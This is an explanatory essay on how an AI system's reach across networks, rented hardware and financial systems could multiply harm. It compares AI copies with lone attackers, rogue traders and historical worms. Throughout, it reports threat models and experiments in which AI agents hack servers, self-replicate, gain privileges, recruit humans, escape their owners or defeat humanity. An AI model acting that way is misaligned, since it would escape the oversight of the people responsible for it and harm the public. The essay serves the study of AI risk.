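# How an AI system's reach across networks, devices and financial systems could multiply harm beyond what one person can do

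## What an AI system's reach is, and why it might multiply harm

An AI system's reach is the set of machines, accounts and people that its running copies can act on. A chatbot without tools reaches only the person who reads its replies. A system that can run commands on a company's servers, send email in the company's name and pay its suppliers reaches much further.

Some AI safety researchers argue that a system with harmful aims and wide reach could do far more damage than a person with the same aims. Software can run in many places at once, works quickly, and keeps going until someone stops every copy. Critics answer that large models need scarce hardware, that breaking into other people's machines is hard, and that a system running unattended soon breaks down. Much of the disagreement is about how many copies could run, for how long, and at whose expense.

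The argument about reach is part of a wider debate about "loss of control". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use that term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They trace the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and find no consensus on it among experts. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch them first. An AI system's reach would matter even if the worst result were fraud or sabotage on a scale that no single criminal could manage.

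### Weights, copies and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with suitable hardware can run once they have the file. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and engineers measure its speed in tokens, or word fragments, per second. Large models normally run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, but models vary widely in size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used one model with about 119 gigabytes of weights, which ran on two high-end GPUs. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), Saxton loaded a 768-megabyte model onto a cheap single-board computer at home.

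Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

A model on its own only turns input into output. Engineers enable it to act by connecting it to a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and harness together are called an agent, which can use a command line or a browser to carry out a task in many steps. Each running instance of a model is called a copy. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, in one data centre or on several continents, and a copy with its own stored weights and hardware can run without the others.

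A system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A worm is a program that spreads this way from computer to computer. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits (techniques or pieces of code that use a software flaw to gain access to a machine) and can't spread to machines where those exploits fail. An AI worm uses a model to decide how to proceed at each machine.

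An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. Examples include an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task sooner and one that works against its owners. A system can be misaligned in either way without being conscious or feeling anything about people.

### How reach grows

Researchers have no settled word for reach. The nearest terms are "affordances" and "permissions", which come from *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer it, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. For example, an email account is an affordance, and authority to send messages without a human's approval is a permission.

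An AI system's reach usually grows when somebody deploys it and connects it to things. Saxton's experiment is a small example. He gave a model three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. According to Saxton, it followed the rules and then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Such a mistake is harmless with a light switch, but Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Bengio and colleagues observe that a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity. They add that it also matters how critical the connected systems are, since a fault in a power grid or a payment network does more damage than the same fault elsewhere.

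The access granted to an AI system also tends to widen. Limits on access take time and money to design, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push deployers towards spending less on them. Stix and colleagues suggest that a future system could also manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access.

Renting hardware can also extend an AI system's reach. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the two GPUs their largest model needed, and $1 to $2 for the single GPU their smaller models needed. A thousand copies of a smaller model, each on its own GPU, would cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour, which a moderately successful criminal could afford for an afternoon. The renter may be a human user, or the system itself if it has funds and can pass cloud companies' identity checks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still counted those checks among the steps that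 models could not reliably complete. AI systems might also recruit human allies to rent servers for them, as in a scenario in Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. On paper the hardware would then belong to a person, and the authorities would have little reason to look at it.

Lastly, a system can extend its reach by breaking into other computers. Air and colleagues had agents hack weakly defended test servers and set up working copies there. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that cheap open models might be months away from spreading across household gadgets (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The supporting tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

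Granted, bought and taken reach differ most in who can withdraw them. A company can revoke access it has granted in minutes, if someone there has noticed the problem. A cloud provider can close an account, but its staff first have to distinguish that customer from the many who rent GPUs for honest reasons. Someone has to find a hacked machine before they can remove the copy on it, and once an agent spreads by itself, Air and colleagues write, "every copy must be disabled".

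### Five premises and the main objection

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. One AI system can act as many copies at once.
2. It can spread to machines that nobody gave it.
3. It can obtain money and act on markets.
4. A misaligned system would actually do these things.
5. Institutions would respond too late to prevent most of the harm.

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes includes a version of most of these steps, as part of an argument for a much larger claim, that AI systems could defeat humanity outright. He sets superintelligence aside and supposes that AI systems are only about as able as skilled people. They could still earn money, buy hardware and run more copies of themselves on it, until they rivalled the human population in number. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the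 internet. He concedes that people could make things harder for the AI systems by unplugging the servers, but he expects a large population of them to find a way round it. That response assumes the population is already large, so it is much weaker for a system with a few dozen copies.

Not every premise has to hold in every case. If a company runs ten thousand copies of a system inside the banks that are its customers, those copies have wide reach without breaking into anything or earning money, and only the premises about copies, inclination and slow response matter. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky thinks that people will do most of the work of multiplying AI systems, because it is profitable. But a system that has escaped its owners has nobody paying for its hardware, so it has nothing to run on unless it can break into machines or raise money.

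Critics' main objection is that hardware, access and upkeep will keep the number of copies of this escaped system small. Each copy needs a machine with enough memory, a way onto it, and continued access after things go wrong. Air and colleagues concede much of this. They say that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones an agent can get into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models were good at obtaining computing power but weaker at setting up copies on it and keeping access, though newer models have made part of that result out of date. The objection is serious for bought and taken reach, but it has little bearing on granted reach, because there the people who deployed the system pay for the machines and keep them working.

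### The arithmetic of a multiplier

Behind the phrase "risk multiplier" there is a simple product:

harm = copies acting × harmful acts per copy per hour × harm per act × hours until stopped

In an invented example, each harmful act does one unit of harm, such as the loss from one defrauded account. A person who commits 5 such acts an hour for 40 hours before the police step in causes 200 units of harm. A system of 1,000 copies, each committing 50 acts an hour, causes 100,000 units even if it is stopped after 2 hours. That is 500 times the harm in a twentieth of the time. The number of copies multiplies the harm by 1,000 and the faster pace multiplies it by 10, while the shorter time divides it by 20.

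To limit this system to the person's 200 units just by responding faster, defenders would have to stop all thousand copies within about 14 seconds. If they still took two hours to respond, they could allow no more than two copies. These figures are not forecasts, but they show why so much of the dispute is about how many copies could run and how soon anyone could stop them.

The pace of 50 acts an hour is also invented, and the true pace could be higher or lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future model that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of the software it uses may slow it down. For example, if a bank takes a day to clear a payment, an AI system has to wait as long as a person would.

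The product is correct only under conditions that a real attack would often fail to meet. One is that the copies do not duplicate or obstruct each other's work. If the copies pick independently and at random from 100,000 possible victims, their 100,000 acts would reach only about 63,000 different people. Copies can also obstruct each other more directly, for instance if a burst of near-identical attempts leads the bank to lock every account.

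Harm also stops growing when the system runs out of targets. If only 10,000 accounts are vulnerable to this fraud, and each can lose its unit only once, total harm stops at 10,000 units, or 50 times the person's, however many copies of the system are running.

The multiple of 500 also depends on each act doing equal harm. A careful thief targets the richest accounts first. If the person's 200 victims lose 50 units each, and the system's 100,000 lose one unit each on average, the multiple falls to 10. Assuming equal harm can also make the multiple too low. Stix and colleagues warn of cascading failures that leave little time to respond in complex settings such as critical infrastructure. In a power network, a thousand simultaneous faults may well do more than a thousand times the harm of one.

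The number of copies is also fixed in the example, but a self-replicating system would make more. Stopping a ten-hour attack one hour early prevents a tenth of the harm if the number of copies is fixed, but about half if it doubles every hour.

### Could it, and would it?

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Of these two, the product estimates only severity (strictly, it is a harm multiplier), so it doesn't cover whether a system would begin to cause harm. Probability depends partly on the system's inclination, which researchers usually call its propensity. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as those it tends to display in real use.

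Air and colleagues measured capability by prompting their agents to break into a server and copy themselves onto it. A high success rate in such a test is evidence of what an agent can do when asked, but not of its propensity, or how often it would try unasked. A lack of recorded attempts does not show that a model is safe either, because it may never have had the chance to try. Bengio and colleagues therefore list three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to cause harm.

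Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay deliberately leaves aside why AI systems would attack anyone. He argues that a person who accepts that AI systems could defeat humanity should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". This is a fair reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk, because even systems capable of vast harm would pose little risk if they were unlikely enough to attempt it. The more deployments there are, the lower that likelihood would need to be in each one, since behaviour that is extremely rare in any single deployment could still occur somewhere among many millions.

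The inclination can also come from a person. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of an AI worm as a separate threat from an agent that replicates on its own initiative, and they see fewer barriers to it. A criminal with an open-weight model already has the weights, while a rogue frontier model would first have to get its own off its developer's servers or recreate them.

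## How much harm one person can do

A person who wants to do harm has one body, limited hours and a good deal to lose. Someone who worked at it for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would put in 80,000 hours, but very few people would last that long, because they tire, change their minds, fall ill or go to prison. A thousand copies of an AI system, running day and night, would work 80,000 hours in under three and a half days.

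Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, avoided capture for longer than most lone attackers. He posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, fewer than one a year, killing three people and injuring 23. He had no accomplices to betray him, but his brother recognised his ideas in a manifesto printed in a newspaper and told the FBI.

Bigger plans usually need other people, and each of them may refuse, or agree and then inform. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of going to the police, independently of the others. A plot then stays secret 77% of the time with 5 accomplices, 36% with 20 and 0.6% with 100. Secrecy generally gets harder as a group grows, although real accomplices don't act independently. One arrest can frighten the rest into talking, while a close-knit gang may keep quiet for decades.

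Fear of punishment restrains even people who are good at hiding. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers from 2008. It spread further than the Ukrainian criminals behind it had intended, and it drew so much attention from security experts that the gang never dared use it for a major attack. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is prepared to die in an attack, but that person can attack only once.

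### Two traders

One person can do far more harm with access to somebody else's systems. Nick Leeson ran the futures trading of Barings, a British merchant bank, in Singapore. He was also in charge of the office that settled and recorded his trades, so nobody independent checked them, and he hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision later found that the hidden loss grew from £208 million at the end of 1994 to £827 million when the bank collapsed in late February 1995. About three-quarters of it came in those last eight weeks, while Leeson was enlarging his bets on the Japanese market. The loss exceeded the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

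By January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at Société Générale in Paris, had built up unauthorised positions of about €50 billion, more than the bank's stock market value, and hidden them with fictitious trades. The bank sold the positions over three days in a falling market and lost €6.4 billion. After subtracting about €1.5 billion of concealed gains from 2007, it announced a loss of €4.9 billion, which remains the official figure. A Paris court ordered Kerviel to repay the full €4.9 billion in 2010. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the sum to €1 million because the bank's weak controls had contributed so much to the loss.

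Each man used access his bank had given him to pursue aims it had not intended, though neither was trying to damage his employer. This makes a rogue trader about the nearest human counterpart to a misaligned AI system with granted reach. In terms of the previous section's product, both men had one body and ordinary working hours, but the harm per act was enormous because each order drew on a bank's balance sheet. Trading software has since lost money much faster than either of them. The two men still had to deceive their colleagues every day, and when those colleagues noticed, the trading ended and both went to prison.

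Rogue traders' losses overstate the harm to society. Nick Leeson lost Barings £827 million, but whoever took the other side of his trades made money, so a good part of that sum changed hands rather than disappearing. When a worm wipes a hospital's records, nobody makes a matching gain.

### One author, many machines

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, used software to cause harm in many places at once. On 2 November 1988 he released a worm onto the early internet. He had meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself, and it infected the same machines repeatedly until they became very slow or crashed. The usual estimate, which began as a guess, is that it infected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. The US General Accounting Office reported cost estimates ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. A federal court sentenced Morris to three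 years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris needed no accomplices, and once he released the worm, it spread without further work from him. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A person's second thoughts normally put some limit on the harm they do, but by the time Morris had his, the worm no longer depended on him.

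A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major computer worms between 1998 and 2023, 13 of them from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti, who use the dataset, attribute eight of those 13 to lone hackers, with a question mark on five of the eight. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million computers without the involvement of any AI system, and one estimate puts the work behind it at two person-weeks. By that estimate, it infected roughly 600,000 computers for each hour its author worked.

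The damage those early worms did is very uncertain. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Most of the early worms clogged networks or sent spam, and only four of the 17 damaged data on a large scale.

It then became harder for one person to do major damage with a worm. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates, which it said were a response to worms. A year later it made updating the default on Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Between 2000 and 2018, the average effort that went into a piece of malicious software grew from about one person-month to ten. Only two worms released after 2009 qualify for Johansmeyer's list, and states released both.

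Halstead and Righetti conclude that lone hackers lost the ability to launch such worms, and that is probably most of the explanation. Motive may also have played a part. Criminals who want money make more by choosing their victims. North Korea's 2017 WannaCry worm brought in about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korean hackers later took up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

### The elite-exploit bottleneck

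What lone hackers lack, according to Halstead and Righetti, is the right kind of exploit. They call an exploit "elite" if it meets four conditions:

- It works without the victim clicking on or opening anything.
- It lets an attacker run code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives that code an administrator's rights or better.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

A worm with such an exploit can spread by itself and do serious damage wherever it lands.

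The best evidence that a shortage of skill limits the harm attackers can do comes from the leak of EternalBlue, an exploit that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly took almost a year to develop. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, along with other stolen tools. Within a month North Korean hackers had released WannaCry, and in June Russian hackers released NotPetya. Both worms used EternalBlue. Nobody had launched a worm on that scale in the eight years before the leak.

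Prices support the same conclusion. Brokers offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti argue that there are so many lone hackers that the price of elite exploits would collapse if they could make them.

But the leak also suggests that turning an exploit into a destructive worm is hard, at least for people without help. EternalBlue was free to anyone for weeks while many machines were still vulnerable, and no lone hacker is known to have built a major destructive worm with it. Even WannaCry, which a state team built, was full of mistakes. One unidentified author did release a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, but it carried nothing destructive, and the author shut it down within weeks, after the press had noticed it. An AI system that could write elite exploits could probably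 help with building the worm too.

A destructive worm may not need an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti's reviewers suggested that an attacker might combine many weaker exploits, or use a worm that rewrites its own code as it spreads. The study leaves out self-rewriting worms, so its estimates cover only people who use AI to write software that doesn't adapt after release.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

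WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in around seven hours before a security researcher found a kill switch in its code and activated it. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion, possibly as much as $4 billion. They have little confidence in the lower figure, which they scaled up from the costs to hospitals in England.

One estimate of the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack is about $10 billion. The Russian hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread through companies with Ukrainian offices, including the shipping firm Maersk, and even reached companies in Russia. The estimate relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added together $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms hit directly and $7.3 billion in revenue lost by those firms' customers. Some of that revenue will have gone to competitors, which makes the total too high, but the study also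 leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives only $2.6 billion.

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry might have had no kill switch, NotPetya might have spread from one organisation to another as WannaCry did, and either might have used a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Simple extrapolations of the worst-case damage in 2017 range from $25 billion, counting only the replacement of ruined computers, to several trillion dollars, if WannaCry had kept doubling for another 13 hours. Halstead and Righetti don't believe the high figures, because defenders would have begun to disconnect machines, and a company that has already closed after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less when the rest fail. They estimate damage on the order of $100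 billion, close to the $85 billion to $193 billion that the insurer Lloyd's calculated for a similar scenario. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

If those estimates are roughly right, NotPetya did more economic damage than Leeson and Kerviel combined. The attack required state hackers and a stolen exploit. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if a lone hacker could get a similar exploit from an AI model.

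### Willing people and able people

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, they estimate the probability that an attacker could develop an elite exploit with a year's effort, and the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch a data-damaging worm that year if able. They also asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, for the same estimates. Each cell below gives the median estimates of the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

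| Attacker (estimated number) | Able to develop an elite exploit | At least one willing |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (about 1 million) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Lone professional (10,000 to 100,000) | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of 10 (100 to 1,000) | 6%, 1%, 25% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| State-level team of 100 (10 to 50) | 33%, 27%, 70% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 (about 5) | 95%, 94%, 95% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

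Large-scale attacks are rare at present in large part because most people who would carry them out lack the means, and most states with the means have reasons to hold back.

The 99% for hobbyists in the right-hand column is the chance that at least one of them is willing to cause harm in a given year, not the share who are. If each of a million hobbyists had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being willing in a given year, the chance that at least one was willing would still be above 99.9%. For a group of five with the same individual odds, it would be 0.005%. Much of the difference between hobbyists and states therefore comes from the size of each group.

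To combine the classes, Halstead and Righetti multiply ability by willingness to get a probability p for each, and then calculate:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Ability here also includes the rest of the work of building a worm. The authors' own medians give about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. The two such attacks since 2009 suggest about 13% a year. A gap of that size is not surprising with so few attacks.

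### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey people on how this would change if AI removed the bottleneck. They invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters replied but only 4 experts did. The expert medians in the table above come from those 4 experts.

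A survey asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They were also told to assume that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards. Under those conditions, the median expert estimated a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, 3.5 times the experts' estimate without the AI advance. The median superforecaster estimated 15%, three times the superforecasters' estimate without it.

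The median expert's forecast of expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because the historical average is nearer $1 billion a year. They put more weight on their own model, in which the AI advance adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major attack alone.

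The median respondent in both groups thought two precautions would lower the risk: keeping the model on the company's servers with safeguards, and giving selected defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either would help, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

The study's forecast dates have become outdated faster than the rest of it. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary (its main text has 2032 and 2030). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They don't think the imagined threshold had been crossed when they wrote,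 because Anthropic had not released Mythos without strong safeguards and no single exploit it had demonstrated met all four conditions. The closest failed only because too few machines run the software it attacks. They say it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would cross the threshold.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. They chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can ever check the accuracy of most answers, because they concern an imagined situation, and respondents could not discuss their reasoning with one another. The tripling is still only the opinion of about 20 people, but it is stronger evidence than the dollar figures because both groups arrived at about the same ratio from quite different starting points.

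### People who direct AI agents

A person who directs AI agents has something more like a staff than a conventional computer worm, and such people existed by late 2026.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers ran agent software originally written for security testing, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC thought the agents helped attackers because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run at scale (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

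The title of the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is a fair summary of its findings. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and their tools could do no more than those a typical attacker could already get. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might not last. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw.

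This change was also recent. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that at the start of November officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The phrase "not novel" describes the attacks of one autumn. By December the NCSC was describing a step change in what AI can do for attackers, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

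A person who directs AI agents still sets their aims and pays for them, and the police can still arrest that person. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A misaligned system would be different, because its goals would no longer be any person's.

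| | A person | A person with fixed software | A person directing AI agents | A misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides each step | The person | The author, in advance | The agents, towards the person's aims | The system's copies |
| Places at once | One | Up to millions of machines | As many as the person can pay for | As many as it has hardware for |
| Main limits | Hours, access, accomplices | Targets must share a flaw the author planned for | Money, and targets' basic security | Hardware, access, upkeep |
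| Fear of punishment | Restrains most people | Restrains the author, but only until release | Restrains the person | No clear equivalent |
| What ends it | Arrest, death, or colleagues who notice | Security updates, or a mistake in the code | Arrest, closed accounts, better security | Someone stops every copy |
| Example | Kaczynski, Leeson, Kerviel | Morris, ILOVEYOU | The attacks of autumn 2026 | No known case of large-scale harm |

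A case can move from the third column to the fourth without anyone planning it, for example if a person releases an AI worm and then loses control of it, as Morris lost control of his worm.

### Compared with an organisation

One fair objection is that a single person is the wrong comparison. A thousand workers can obviously do more than one, and organisations with thousands of workers already exist, some of them hostile. Halstead and Righetti's top class consists of about five states, each able to put a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation. The operation that included Stuxnet, the worm the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion in all. A system of a thousand copies has no advantage in numbers over such an opponent.

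This seems right about capability, and it makes the multiplier somewhat less alarming, since the world has lived with hostile states and criminal gangs for a long time.

The objection leaves out the reasons attackers have for restraint. States hold back from destructive worms because the damage may spread back to them or their allies, because other governments may retaliate, and because a good exploit is more useful to them for spying. Criminal gangs worry about losing the protection of the government that tolerates them. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on an American fuel pipeline had caused a diplomatic incident. A misaligned AI system with no territory and no government to please might have fewer reasons for restraint, but it would still have some. A system that runs in data centres needs electricity and a working internet,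 so a worm that wrecked them would harm it too.

Organisations also consist of people, who can refuse orders or go to the press. Relying heavily on this would be a mistake, because states have committed the worst crimes in history with the help of many people who obeyed.

The last difference is how quickly and cheaply a workforce can be assembled. A state needs decades to build a hacking service, and other states can see it happening. At the rental prices Air and colleagues quote, a thousand copies of a small model cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour to run. Those copies are far less capable than a thousand state hackers, but the price of any given level of AI ability has been falling, while the price of a trained specialist has not. An organisation is therefore the right comparison for judging what a large AI system could do, but a person is still a useful comparison for judging how many such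 systems there might be and how little it might take to start one.

### When destruction becomes cheap

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers an extreme case, in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make from materials anyone could buy. In reality they are difficult to make, but nobody knew that beforehand. Some of the world's billions of people would use such a weapon, whether from ideology, hatred, or a wish to extort money. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act even if they suffered greatly for it, and police forces that mostly act after a crime could not stop them all.

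Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has acquired much stronger means of preventing crime and governing itself globally. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world's economic output for more than a decade. Preventing devastation from cheap weapons could mean watching almost everyone almost all the time. Bostrom discusses the dangers of such surveillance himself, and many readers have taken them as a reason to reject the remedy, though that doesn't show that the problem is unreal.

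The worms of 1999 to 2004 were a mild test of the idea, with mixed results. As Bostrom would predict, once it became easy to disrupt millions of computers, people willing to do it turned up within months, several of them just to show off. But defenders made it hard again within a few years. They could learn from each worm because it left the world largely intact. Bostrom's argument is about technologies whose first few uses would do too much damage for anyone to learn from them, and even a $100 billion worm would fall far short of his definition.

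His argument also holds without a misaligned AI system, as long as many people have a tool that works and a few of them have bad motives. Halstead and Righetti's respondents estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If AI enabled a quarter of them to develop elite exploits, between 2,500 and 25,000 individuals would have an ability that only a few states and specialist firms have today.

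## One AI system acting as many copies

Critics dispute this premise the least of the argument's five, because companies already run many copies of their models. For example, Anthropic explains that in Claude's Research feature, one agent plans a search and then creates others to carry it out in parallel. It is still unclear how many copies the available hardware could run, and how far they would behave as a single system.

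### What a second copy costs

Training a leading model takes months on many thousands of GPUs, but the developer pays for that only once. Another copy needs only the file of weights and a machine to run it on. The 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues used would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it would run on two rented GPUs. A surgeon's knowledge can't be copied this way, so it takes about 30 years from birth for another person to become a surgeon.

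A second copy often doesn't need its own machine. A GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory to produce a token, and it can use one reading to produce the next token in dozens of conversations. Companies that serve models to the public group requests this way, so a single busy server usually runs many copies.

Copies of the same weights can also look like different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two models with identical weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards. A firm that used one model to check the other's work would get a much less independent check than it might expect from two models with different names.

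Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists advantages that a software mind would have over a brain. One is speed, since transistors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Another is that software can fill the available hardware with exact copies of itself, whereas people reproduce slowly and children are born without their parents' knowledge. Bostrom also expects copies to share goals, which would spare them the effort that human organisations waste because their members want different things. He calls a group of identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan". Its members could also pool what they learn by exchanging files.

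Duplication has turned out much as he described. The comparison of transistors with neurons is less informative, because today's models need tens or hundreds of billions of operations to produce one token, though they still write far faster than people. Pooled learning isn't automatic, because a deployed copy can use what another has found only if the harness stores it somewhere both can read. Shared goals are the most doubtful, because an agent's aims come partly from its weights and partly from its instructions, and two copies with the same weights can have opposite instructions.

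### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes puts a number on duplication. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He supposes that around 2036 someone builds a model able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Then:

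10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this number as a starting point, because the copies could look for ways to run more of themselves on the same machines.

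Nobody has yet trained a model using 10^30 operations. If a good current GPU sustains roughly 10^15 operations per second, that training would occupy about 127 million GPUs for three months.

The same calculation for a real model gives a much smaller number. Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion weights. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes two. The number of weights cancels out:

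tokens the training computation could have produced = 3 × tokens in the training data

The computing power that trained Llama could generate about 47 trillion tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second without a break would produce about 1.6 billion a year, so the same computing power could run about 30,000 copies for a year.

That count is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's. His assumption about the computing power needed to run a copy is within a factor of three of what Llama needs to produce 50 tokens a second, about 4 × 10^13 operations per second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the training run. Developers of the leading models now rarely publish such details, but a model trained on more data than Llama would give a higher count.

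Other corrections could raise or lower the count. If training lasted three months, the same machines could run 120,000 copies at once for three months. Generating text tends to use GPUs less efficiently than training does, which lowers the count. Copies that work together also use much of their computation to share information. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent did for an equivalent task, so 30,000 copies in teams might do the work of 3,000 to 10,000 working alone. But a company with hundreds of millions of customers also has a lot of hardware for serving them, so its training machines no longer limit how many copies it can run.

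A developer today could plausibly run enough copies of an AI system to match the workforce of one or several large companies, but not enough to rival the human population. That difference matters a great deal for Karnofsky's claim about defeating humanity. It matters less for the narrower claim that one system could do more harm than one person, because a thousand copies could be enough for that.

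### Ten thousand clerks

Copies of one AI model share their weights and often their instructions, so whatever makes one copy fail may make the others fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call correlated failure. In a large human staff, people's failings are mostly their own. One clerk's theft doesn't make the other clerks steal, so the staff is safer than its size suggests.

Suppose a bank employs 10,000 clerks, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of acting badly in a given year. A second bank uses 10,000 copies of one model that share a single 1 in 10,000 chance, so either all of them act badly or none does. Both banks average one bad actor a year. But the bank with clerks has at least one bad clerk in 63% of years, and ten or more only about once in nine million years. At the bank with copies, no copy acts badly in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and in the remaining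 year all 10,000 do.

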